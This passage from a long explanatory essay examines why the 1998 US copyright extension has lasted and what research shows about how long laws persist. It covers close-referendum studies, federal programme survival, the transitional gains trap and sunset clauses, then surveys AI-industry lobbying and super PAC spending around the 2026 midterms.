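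These explanations can all be true, and owners may have wanted an extension but decided not to ask for one. Suppose that another 20 years would have been worth $500 million to them and that a campaign would have cost $20 million. A campaign with a 50 percent chance of success would be worth $250 million on average, but one with a 2 percent chance would be worth only $10 million, half its cost. A bill would also have let Google demand something in return, as the restaurants had in 1998, and owners had the most to lose on section 512. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each consideration mattered, because a campaign that nobody starts leaves no bills or votes to study.

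### Why the courts did not take the years back

The Constitution allows Congress to grant copyright "for limited Times". In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the challengers accepted that life plus 70 years was a limited time for a new work, but argued that Congress could not later extend a copyright beyond the term in force when the author obtained it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two.

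Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that "limited" means confined within bounds, not permanently fixed. She gave great weight to Congress's practice since 1790 of applying every new term to existing works as well as future ones. Eldred's side warned that Congress could make copyright perpetual through repeated extensions, but she answered that the 1998 act crossed no constitutional line that the acts of 1831, 1909 and 1976 had not. The Court then asked only whether the act was rational. It accepted the aim of matching the European term and left the wisdom of the policy to Congress. Each earlier extension had therefore made the next one easier to defend in court as well as in Congress.

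Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that Congress could not prolong a copyright, for the same reasons that the Court had said in 1964 that a state could not prolong a patent past its expiry date. Justice Stephen Breyer, also dissenting, drew on the economists' brief and concluded that the new term was economically close to perpetual.

The ruling left Congress free to extend copyright again, so constitutional law cannot explain why it didn't in 2018. It also meant that only Congress could undo the 1998 extension. In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the Court went further in favor of copyright owners, letting Congress restore copyright to foreign works that had already entered the public domain. *Eldred Golan and their Aftermath* (2024) examines the two rulings together.

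### Why Congress did not take them back

The best-known attempt to shorten copyright was meant to punish Disney for criticising a Florida law that restricted classroom discussion of sexual orientation and gender identity. On 10 May 2022 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the Copyright Clause Restoration Act, saying in a statement quoted by The New Republic that it was time to "take away Disney's special privileges". The bill would have limited new copyrights to the 1909 term of 28 years, renewable once for another 28. It would also have applied the shorter term to existing works owned by the largest entertainment companies, which it defined in a way that targeted Disney. The bill never came to a vote.

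Lawyers objected most strongly to the part of the bill that covered existing works. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. Paul Goldstein, a copyright scholar at Stanford, called the bill "a blatantly unconstitutional taking of property without compensation" in Variety's *Sen. Josh Hawley’s Move to Strip Disney’s Copyrights Called ‘Blatantly Unconstitutional’* (2022). Congress has never shortened the general term, so courts have not had to decide whether he is right. A 2018 Supreme Court patent case, cited by the blog Copyhype, gives his view some support, because the justices cautioned against reading their decision to mean that patents are not property under the Takings Clause. *Eldred* may help owners too, since Ginsburg wrote that authors could reasonably expect their copyrights to include any later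 extension.

If Goldstein is right, repeal would cost the government far more than the extension did. In 1998 Congress gave copyright owners 20 more years without spending public money, because readers and listeners paid. Taking back the years that remain could require the Treasury to pay the owners for them. For this reason, The New Republic suggested that Hawley's bill might end with the government paying Disney billions of dollars.

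Congress could avoid the problem by shortening copyright only for future works, but hardly anyone alive would benefit. Cutting the term for works made for an employer from 95 years to 75 would put a film released in 2027 in the public domain in 2103 instead of 2123. At 7 percent interest, $1 a year over those 20 years is worth about 7 cents today, so no reprint publisher would pay a lobbyist to seek the change.

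Treaties also limit what Congress can do. Bloomberg Law's *‘Steamboat Willie,’ Josh Hawley, and Copyright Terms* (2022) notes that the Berne Convention requires at least the author's life plus 50 years, often longer than the 56 years Hawley proposed. Berne also bars countries from making protection depend on formalities, and Nova Southeastern University argues that his renewal requirement was one. *Stealing Mickey Mouse* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, adds that the bill would have broken the WIPO Copyright Treaty.

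In 2020 the United States accepted a higher minimum in USMCA, its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. Under the terms quoted in IPWatchdog's *USMCA Set To Export U.S. Copyright Law to North American Neighbors* (2020), copyright must last for at least the author's life plus 70 years, or 75 years from publication where the term does not depend on a person's life. Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2024) notes that the governments can enforce this against one another, and that Canada lengthened its own term by 20 years to comply. The United States had copied Europe's term in 1998 and was now requiring its neighbours to have it too. It could not return to life plus 50 without renegotiating the agreement or breaking it.

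Some members of Congress clearly understood that a treaty minimum could restrict later Congresses. The first version of USMCA guaranteed makers of biologic drugs, which come from living organisms, at least 10 years before competitors could use their test data. American law already gave them 12 years, but some members objected that the clause would limit Congress's ability to shorten that period later. The final version dropped the clause but kept the copyright minimum.

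Even so, USMCA protects only part of the 1998 extension. American law gives works made for an employer 95 years from publication, but the agreement requires only 75. Congress could therefore remove all 20 added years from Disney's films without breaking the agreement, although Disney could still claim compensation. The agreement leaves no room to shorten the life-plus-70 term for works by individual authors.

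Dalton's article describes a smaller change that no treaty forbids, which is for the United States to adopt the rule of the shorter term and stop protecting foreign works once their copyright expires in their home country. George Orwell's books are already in the public domain in Britain, but *Nineteen Eighty-Four* will stay in copyright in the United States until the end of 2044. Paul Heald, a law professor at the University of Illinois, called this change "literally costless" for Congress. It would cost Orwell's estate and his American publisher something, and they might claim compensation too. But the main losers would be foreign owners, who cannot vote in the United States, and Congress has still not made the change.

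Shorter copyright terms lack a concentrated interest to lobby for them. Publishers of cheap reprints and makers of films such as *Winnie-the-Pooh: Blood and Honey* profit when copyrights expire, and since 2019 they have had more works to use. But anyone may use a work in the public domain, so a publisher that paid for a campaign to free the novels of 1940 would have to compete with every other publisher as soon as it succeeded. Stigler's oil quota kept new firms from sharing the benefit, whereas ending a copyright lets any firm share it. The technology companies could afford the campaign, but they don't need it. Section 512 already protects their platforms, and, as Rosen observes, companies that train AI on creative works are not waiting for the copyrights to expire.

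### Old recordings in 2018

The same Congress that saw no extension bill gave new federal rights to the owners of sound recordings made before 15 February 1972. Federal copyright had never covered these recordings. State laws did, and federal law let the states continue protecting them until 2067. But courts in New York and Florida had ruled that owners could not use state law to charge broadcasters for playing them, and satellite and internet radio services had a strong argument that they owed nothing for them.

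The Music Modernization Act, which President Trump signed on 11 October 2018, gave owners a federal right to those payments. It protects recordings from 1923 to 1946 for 100 years after publication, those from 1947 to 1956 for 110 years, and later ones until February 2067. A record released in 1950 is therefore protected until the end of 2060, 15 years longer than a song published the same year. As in 1998, the extra income on existing works was a windfall for their owners.

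The act also shortened protection for some recordings. A recording from 1923 could have stayed protected under state law until 2067, but the act made it free to use in 2024. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who had argued Eldred's case, and several public-interest groups objected to an earlier version that lacked these expiry dates. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon helped to get them added, along with an exception that lets people make noncommercial use of recordings no longer on sale. The critics improved the law but did not stop the new royalties.

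Few people outside the music business noticed. The House passed its version 415 to 0, and the Senate approved the final text by unanimous consent, as it had the 1998 extension. The act bears the name of Orrin Hatch, who had introduced the Senate's extension bill in 1997. This time streaming companies supported it too, because another part of the act gave them a single licence for the songs they stream and limited lawsuits over songwriters' unpaid royalties. One music publisher had sued Spotify for at least $1.6 billion.

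Technology companies and the public were powerful opponents when a copyright bill threatened the companies' own business, as SOPA had. In 2018 the prospect of such opposition probably helped to deter a general extension, but streaming companies had no reason to fight for old records to enter the public domain. Taking back the years granted in 1998 would be harder than stopping another extension, because owners would have property claims, a treaty would be an obstacle for individual authors' works, and no industry has enough to gain from repeal to push for it.

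## How long do laws last, and what keeps them in place?

The 1998 copyright extension is still in force after 28 years, but copyright may not be typical. Copyright owners can demand compensation for repeal and are protected by a trade agreement, while most laws have neither protection. Counting the laws that survive for decades also doesn't show how much the original vote mattered, because some had majority support all along and would have passed a few years later if the first attempt had failed. Policy persistence is how much passing a law now raises the chance that it, or a version of it, is in force decades later.

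### Close votes as a natural experiment

In 2023 Oregon had an income tax and neighbouring Washington did not, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century earlier. Freitas-Groff (2023), then finishing an economics doctorate at Stanford, used this example to introduce his research on whether such cases are common. He traced more than 800 state policies that had been put to close referendums since 1900, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

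He kept only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50 percent. If 50.4 percent of voters approve a measure in one state and 49.6 percent approve a similar measure in another, the two electorates wanted their measures about equally, and rain on polling day could account for the difference. But only the first state gets the law. If it still has the law 50 years later and the second state has never adopted it, the narrow result is a plausible cause.

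Economists call this method regression discontinuity. They plot the later outcome against the share of the vote, fit a line to the measures on each side of the threshold, and measure the jump between the two lines at the threshold. Public support rises smoothly as the vote share goes from 49 to 51 percent, but the legal result changes from failure to passage, so a jump in later outcomes must come from passage. Comparing measures that won 70 percent with measures that won 30 percent would not work, because the popular ones would probably have become law eventually anyway.

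Just under 80 percent of the measures that barely passed were in force a century later. Just under 40 percent of those that barely failed were also in force, because supporters had got them through on a later attempt. Most of these later successes came within the first few years or decades. So if 100 measures narrowly pass, about 80 are law a century later, and about 40 of those would not be if the original vote had shifted by a point or two.

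Another study shows an early stage of the same catching up. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) applied regression discontinuity to local votes on preserving land. Towns where a measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than towns where one barely passed.

The gap of about 40 points hardly varied with a policy's topic or political leaning. Freitas-Groff's smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums replicated the result more generally, according to Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*.

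The estimate for a full century is less certain than those for 20 or 40 years, because it relies on the oldest part of the sample, measures that voters decided before the mid-1920s. The method also applies most directly to close votes. A later version of the paper simulates measures with more than 55 percent support, and their persistence after a century is about a quarter smaller, because popular measures tend to pass eventually. That would reduce the estimate from 40 points to about 30.

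### What a campaign buys

Suppose that a campaign can raise a ballot measure's chance of passing from 45 to 55 percent. Passage raises the chance that the policy is in force in any given year of the next century by at least 40 points. Over the century the campaign therefore buys

0.10 × 0.40 × 100 = 4

expected years of the policy. The true figure is higher, because the gap starts out much wider than 40 points and because the sum ignores everything after year 100. By Freitas-Groff's account, charities that fund policy campaigns have usually assumed that a win brings a policy forward by about five years. On that assumption the same campaign would be worth only half a year.

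A campaign may achieve more if nobody else would have taken up the cause. The 40 points measure the effect of getting an existing proposal passed, and some of its supporters would have tried again after a defeat. The estimated effect of a successful campaign rises to around 60 points under a method that allows for repeated attempts. That method assumes that a win on the fifth attempt has the same effect on later policy as a win on the first, which is hard to check.

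Unwanted provisions last too. Suppose that the ten extra points come from an industry that joins the campaign on condition that the measure includes a clause protecting its income. Without this deal, the clause would never have become law. The measure now has a 55 percent chance of passing, so the clause gets 0.55 × 0.40 × 100 = 22 expected years, while the rule the campaigners wanted gains only 4 from the industry's support. The deal is worthwhile only if a year of the rule does at least 5.5 times as much good as a year of the clause does harm. This example assumes that a clause inside a larger measure lasts about as long as a whole measure, but Freitas-Groff had no data on individual provisions within a law.

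### Why people stop asking

Freitas-Groff argues that the outcomes of ballot measures persist because the issues become less salient to politicians and activists. Interest in an issue rises and falls, and measures usually reach the ballot when it is unusually high, so it will probably be lower a few years later. Few people then bother to repeal a measure that passed or revive one that failed. A law that a narrow majority of voters now opposes can stay in force for decades because none of them cares enough to collect the signatures for a repeal.

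He tested several other explanations. The lasting policies did not appear to be simply trivial, since neither his five-point rating of each policy's impact nor official forecasts of its effect on state finances predicted how persistent it was. Old laws that no longer apply to anything did not seem to explain the effect either. Leaving out the arguably obsolete laws made it larger, because legislatures often repeal such laws. He found no evidence that voters came to favor a policy after it passed or that policies built up their own support, but he did find faint signs that some policies led to further steps or to a backlash.

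Salience also helps predict which policies last. Measures were less likely to last if they directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the election campaign. The differences were modest, but they are consistent with Culpepper's work on quiet politics, in which business does well on issues that voters ignore. Policies on those issues may also be the last to change.

Policies that legislators can adjust by degrees also persisted less. Answering questions online as zdgroff (2023), he wrote that proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and that taxes followed a similar pattern. A 2 percent tax can pass after voters have rejected a 4 percent one, but a measure such as a ban on capital punishment leaves less room for compromise.

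A requirement to test AI models is adjustable in this way, because a later legislature can change the threshold for which models it covers, the deadline or the maximum fine. Attention to AI may also keep growing after a law passes, whereas attention to most of the measures in the sample faded. Both points suggest the main duties in an AI law will persist less than the average referendum result. An exemption that few people have heard of would be more likely to stay unchanged.

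None of the estimates comes from AI policy. He had too few cases on any one subject to tell whether pollution rules, for example, behave differently from the rest. His data would also miss cases where voters reject one measure but get much the same result through a quite different law, though he thinks this effect is small. In a separate online comment, he guessed that another risk, apparently that Congress might override a state's policy, could halve the policy's expected life. Technology can also make a law useless long before anyone repeals it. He noted that when policies are this persistent, their effects may depend more on whether the problem they address still exists than on whether the law does.

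### Federal programmes die more often

Older research on federal law found less stability. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) examined all 2,059 domestic programmes that Congress enacted between 1971 and 2003 and showed that it often restructures and terminates them.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised their figures. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing or ending, and a 1 percent chance of being terminated. At 4.5 percent a year, more than a third would change or end within the decade. About 15 percent end within 20 years. Programmes that survive the first decade are much more likely to continue unaltered.

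Elections strongly affect whether a programme survives. When the majority party that created a programme loses 10 percent of its seats, the programme's chance of being ended doubles, and when the party gains 10 percent, the chance falls by 80 percent, according to Good Authority's *the policy consequences of the 2010 election*. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent, about 10 percent of programmes end within a decade. Doubling the yearly risk would raise that to about 18 percent, and cutting it by 80 percent would lower it to about 2 percent. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* cites the first year of the Reagan administration as an example of a spike in programme terminations.

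In their book on repeals, *Congress in Reverse*, Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead reached a similar conclusion about timing. As Patashnik describes it, they found that a law's chance of repeal rises for about a decade after the president signs it. They also found that a law supported by the whole majority party and no one else is more likely to be repealed than one supported by half of each party, even if the vote totals are similar. The 1998 copyright act had broad bipartisan support, and no senator objected to it.

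Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied amendment instead of repeal in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008). They found that political conditions both when Congress passed a major law and afterwards affected how soon it amended the law.

These findings are compatible with Freitas-Groff's, because he counted a policy as in force if a version of it was. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which expanded health insurance, would count as a survivor. But Patashnik points out that Congress got rid of its requirement for individuals to buy insurance, its tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs. Some of the economists who helped design the law had considered its cost controls among its most important parts. Haselswerdt (2014) notes in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* that a later Congress can also leave a programme without money, or expand it beyond what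 its creators planned. An AI safety law could likewise stay in the statute book for decades but lose its testing requirement in its third year.

Many programmes also differ from the typical referendum measure in needing money from Congress each year, which gives their opponents an annual chance to attack them. Stuart Kasdin, whom the Niskanen Center interviewed alongside Patashnik, found that federal programmes survive better when they work through the tax code or as entitlements, which pay everyone who qualifies without an annual vote on the amount. A prohibition can remain law without a budget, but the agency that enforces it needs one.

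### Obstacles, beneficiaries and investments

Repealing a federal law is hard partly because it requires passing another law. A repeal bill must get through committees in both chambers, pass the House, usually win 60 of the 100 Senate votes to end debate, and go to the president, who can veto it. Opponents can stop it at any of these points. A law can therefore stay in force after the majority that passed it is gone, as long as 41 senators are willing to defend it. Congress can avoid the 60-vote requirement for changes to taxes and spending by using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. It did this in 2017 to cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero.

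These procedural obstacles probably matter less than they appear to. Some states require more than a simple majority to pass a ballot measure, which also makes repeal harder. Repeals were slightly rarer in those states in Freitas-Groff's data, but the estimates were noisy and the overall pattern was much the same. How hard it was to get a measure on the ballot also made little difference. If procedure were the main reason laws last, they should have lasted noticeably longer in states with harder procedures.

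Patashnik puts more weight on the people who benefit from a law. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he followed major federal reforms after they passed and found that the political fight over them continued for a long time. The reforms that last create groups with a stake in them. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays hospitals and insurers and brings federal money to state governments, and all of them defend it. This is why he told the Niskanen Center that organised interests are a better guide to a law's future than opinion polls taken when it passes.

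Patashnik also writes that the laws most likely to fail spread their benefits across a large public and impose heavy short-term losses on a small group. After the vote, the losers can try again through a new lawsuit, a new Congress or a friendlier regulator, while the beneficiaries may not notice that anything has changed. A safety rule for AI developers fits this description closely. A law that required developers to pay for training text would be in a stronger position, because the publishers receiving the money would notice at once if it stopped.

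Freitas-Groff's results seem to contradict this, since he found no sign that policies create their own support. But he averaged over hundreds of state measures, many of which benefited no particular group, while Patashnik studied a few large reforms in detail. A law with an organised constituency may gain extra protection that does not show up in the average. Patashnik's cases cannot show how large that protection is, because he chose them for their importance rather than at random.

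A law can also last because companies have spent money on the assumption that it will. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, carriers rebuilt their networks around large hub airports and new airlines entered the business. Congress also closed the agency that had set fares and routes, so supporters of the old system lost the institution they would have needed to restore it. By contrast, the tax reform of 1986 removed many special deductions in return for lower rates but did little to stop industries from asking for new deductions, and later Congresses granted them.

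Spending on compliance can even lead a regulated company to oppose repeal. A car maker that has paid to redesign its engines has little to gain from a rule change that spares its slower rivals the same expense. When the Trump administration moved to weaken national emissions standards in 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet stricter ones. General Motors and Toyota sided with the administration, so the effect was not uniform. An AI developer that already had a testing department might defend a testing law for the same reason, particularly if its smaller competitors had none.

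### The transitional gains trap

A privilege can be hard to abolish even when it no longer makes anyone rich. The economist Gordon Tullock explained why in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), using taxi licences as one example.

Suppose that a city gives 1,000 drivers free licences and forbids anyone else to drive a taxi. Fares rise, and each licence brings in $10,000 a year in rent, on top of what a driver could earn in similar work. A driver who retires can sell the licence, and at 7 percent interest the right to $10,000 a year for ever is worth

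$10,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ $143,000.

The first driver got the licence free and made $143,000 from it. The buyer borrows that sum and pays $10,000 a year in interest, which uses up all the extra income and leaves an ordinary wage. A generation later, nearly everyone who holds a licence has paid full price for it, and passengers still pay the higher fares.

If the city now lets anyone drive a taxi, the licences become worthless, and each holder loses $143,000 and may still have the loan to repay. The holders will fight repeal as hard as if the law were making them rich, and they have a much better claim to sympathy than the first drivers did. Tullock concluded that governments should be very careful not to create such privileges, because there may be no fair way to end them.

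In principle the city could buy the licences back. Suppose passengers lose $12 million a year because of the limit, of which $10 million goes to licence holders and $2 million is the loss from trips that people no longer take because of the price. At 7 percent interest, ending the limit would be worth about $171 million to passengers and compensating the holders would cost about $143 million, so the city as a whole would be about $28 million better off. But somebody would have to propose a $143 million tax to compensate the licence holders, and each passenger would gain too little to campaign for it.

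Such a trap can end without repeal, as it did with New York's taxi licences. The city limited the number of these licences, called medallions, in 1937, when they cost $10 each. By 2014 they sold for about $1 million. Then Uber and Lyft offered rides that passengers booked by phone, which the medallion law did not cover, and the price of medallions collapsed. Many owners were immigrant drivers who had borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2021 the city agreed to spend public money on reducing their debts, so the public paid some compensation even though the limit on medallions was still in force.

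The trap can arise even without a licence that people can sell. Suppose a state requires a lawyer to approve every will that an AI system drafts. Fees for wills rise at first, so more students train as lawyers and law schools charge more, until new lawyers earn only enough to justify the cost of their training. The public still pays for the approvals, and repeal would hurt young lawyers with large student loans. Copyright works in much the same way, since anyone who bought a song catalogue after 1998 paid for the extra 20 years of protection.

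### Laws with an expiry date

Legislatures can try to avoid these problems with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it. The law's supporters then have to act to keep it, rather than its opponents having to act to end it. Instead of getting a repeal through every committee and vote, opponents need only block the renewal at one of those points, or wait.

A sunset clause is a serious risk to any law whose supporters want it to last. About 85 percent of federal programmes survive for 20 years, according to Patashnik's figures. A law that had to be renewed every five years would need a 96 percent chance of renewal each time to match that rate over four renewals. If the chance were 80 percent each time, only about two in five such laws would still be in force after the fourth renewal.

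Whether a temporary law gets renewed depends heavily on who pushes for renewal. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban had majority support in polls in 2004, but the gun lobby opposed it and Congress let it expire. In 1981 Congress created a temporary tax credit for companies' research spending, which it renewed more than a dozen times and made permanent in 2015. Large companies could calculate what the credit was worth to them each year, while millions of people each had only a small interest in the weapons ban.

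In 2021, when Democrats could not afford to make all their new social programmes permanent, Patashnik advised them to put short expiry dates on benefits with a strong constituency, such as dental care for the elderly, because even a Republican Congress would come under pressure to renew them. Patashnik also advised making programmes with scattered or politically weak beneficiaries as permanent as possible, with a minimum of a decade. By this reasoning, an AI safety rule is a poor candidate for a sunset clause, while a payment to publishers or a tax break for AI developers would probably survive one.

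Renewal also gives lobbyists a recurring occasion to press for what they want. The law professor Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that temporary tax provisions suit legislators because the industries that depend on them must return every few years with arguments and campaign contributions. Before 1998, the approaching expiry of old copyrights gave songwriters and film companies a similar reason to lobby. Each renewal is a chance to widen the law as well as keep it, and a bill that must pass by a certain date attracts unrelated requests.

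Temporary laws can also become permanent once the attention that led to them has faded. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 sections to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

Expiry dates are useful in a field that changes quickly. A definition of dangerous AI models based on the computing power used to train them may be out of date within a few years, and an expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit it. But they can get much of this benefit while keeping the law in force, by requiring regular reviews or letting an agency update the threshold. When a clause protects an industry's income, an expiry date helps everyone else. The industry will lobby for renewal, but it will have to win a new vote each time, and its opponents can stop it by blocking the bill at any one stage.

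## Which industries are lobbying over AI law, and what have they won?

An industry that gets a clause into one of the first AI laws may keep it for decades, so companies have a strong reason to lobby while legislatures are still writing those laws. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counted about 3,400 lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022. The companies that pay them often want opposite things.

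### Who wants what

Federal law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported $260,000 for 2023 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported $280,000 for 2023 and about $3 million for 2025. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported about $26 million for 2025. The reports do not divide spending by subject, and Meta also lobbies on child safety, privacy and taxes, so nobody can work out what the industry spends on AI law alone.

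Large technology companies generally want a single federal AI law that overrides state laws (preemption). They press for it partly through trade groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). Anthropic has endorsed several state safety bills. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

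Investors in AI start-ups are among the strongest opponents of regulation. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm holds stakes in many AI companies, say that regulation protects the largest developers from smaller rivals and helps China. Their claim about large developers is similar to Peltzman's account of drug regulation.

Chip makers care most about exports. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made companies such as Nvidia offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, and Microsoft, a large buyer of these chips, supported it. In December 2025, with few voters following either decision, Congress left the measure out of the annual defence bill and President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

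Industries threatened by AI have won narrower laws, mostly in the states. Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to stop people from using AI to imitate a singer's voice without permission. The music industry campaigned for it, and no legislator voted against it. In 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy, with the support of the state's association of social workers. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their models' training data, which helps authors and artists find out whether a developer used their work. Tennessee's law cost developers little, and large developers did not fight it as they have fought safety bills.

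### The campaign committees

Cryptocurrency companies showed the AI industry how to use elections to influence lawmakers. They funded Fairshake, a super PAC, which is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024, much of it against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who wanted strict rules for cryptocurrency companies. It claimed credit when he lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a large fund, punishing a few opponents and giving money to possible allies in both parties.

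AI developers, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the spending on congressional races came from three groups of committees.

| Committees | Main funders | Aim | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides the states | Lost its three main competitive races and won mostly safe seats |
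| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding safety rules for the largest developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's support a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed in the general election lost |

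Leading the Future started in August 2025, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that it had raised over $100 million by June 2026. Using federal records, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the industry side spent $27.9 million for and against candidates, less than the $44.4 million spent by the safety and union-backed committees. Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

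The records also do not show everything. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit associated with the super PACs. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gifts on elections, but those gifts can pay for other work and free up unrestricted donations for elections.

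Meta worked separately and focused on state legislatures, which have passed most American AI law. In 2025 it set up one committee for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. Federal figures for congressional races don't include that money.

### Alex Bores and the November results

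The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the support for Bores at $19 million because it also counts other groups that favoured regulation.

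Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. It is hard to tell from the result what effect the money had, because people had expected Lasher to win and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, and told the two companies in his victory speech that "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the district will still send a supporter of AI regulation to Congress.

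The spending could still have been worthwhile for the industry. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs partly aim to send a signal to other politicians. If the attack on Bores persuaded ten other legislators not to sponsor a safety bill, it cost about $800,000 per legislator. Nobody can count such legislators, or the copyright campaigns that owners decided not to start. The attack may have had the opposite effect. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

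Leading the Future was more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of direct spending by the AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." The network also backed losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina.

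Public First supported candidates of both parties, so their results give a rough way to separate its influence from the national mood. The Democrats it backed won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. The Republicans it backed lost two races in Texas, one in Alabama and one in Florida, and Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska, was the only one to win a notable race. The results differed by party, so the swing to the Democrats, who gained more than 40 House seats, probably mattered much more than Public First's money. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

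All ten candidates opposed by the union-backed committees lost. Guardrails Alliance named five targets and Tomorrow Together six, with the Ohio senator Jon Husted on both lists. The record is less impressive than it looks because nine of the ten were Republicans in a bad year for their party. The national swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but he is only one case.

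A super PAC's success rate is a poor measure of what it achieves. Fairshake told reporters that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losers. It also lost to Sherrod Brown, who returned to the Senate although the crypto industry spent $64 million against him.

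Local votes on data centres, the large buildings that house AI chips, give evidence of public opinion that depends less on party. Voters in ten states voted against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures. But people may oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, without having a view on whether AI developers should test their models.

### How companies influence officials between elections

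Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture and how companies were pursuing them. The experts worried most about no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials work on, for example by persuading legislators that the main issue is competition with China. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies pay for research or control the computers and data that researchers need. Nine mentioned information management, meaning control over what officials find out about a company's models. Seven mentioned officials' deference to successful technology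 companies, and seven mentioned influence over the press.

These numbers show how many experts thought of each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Experts may notice lobbying more easily than an official's admiration for a famous founder, because lobbying leaves public records. The interviews also cannot show what policy would have been without the companies. For example, a legislator who votes against a bill after hearing from OpenAI may have opposed it already.

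American agencies must usually publish a proposed regulation and invite written comments on it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies were using these comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material, a tactic that legal scholars call information capture. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, removed short comments, form letters and extra attachments, and used language models to find every source cited in the remaining 2,664.

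In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups included more than twice as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Companies mostly cited websites, while their trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as the companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work.

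Commenters of every kind cited their own material. Thirty-eight organisations, only ten of them businesses, accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations. About 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with about 39 percent for universities.

The study covers the comments officials received but not how officials used them. Many of the proposals never became rules, so there was often no outcome to compare with the comments. A company that has already met the agency's staff may have little need for a well-sourced letter. Tran and colleagues note that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the press and congressional testimony, none of which their data cover. They also excluded form letters, one of the main ways threatened workers took part. These included near-identical letters from animators, who wrote that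 developers had trained AI on their work without consent or payment. The researchers left out form letters partly because earlier work had found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules.

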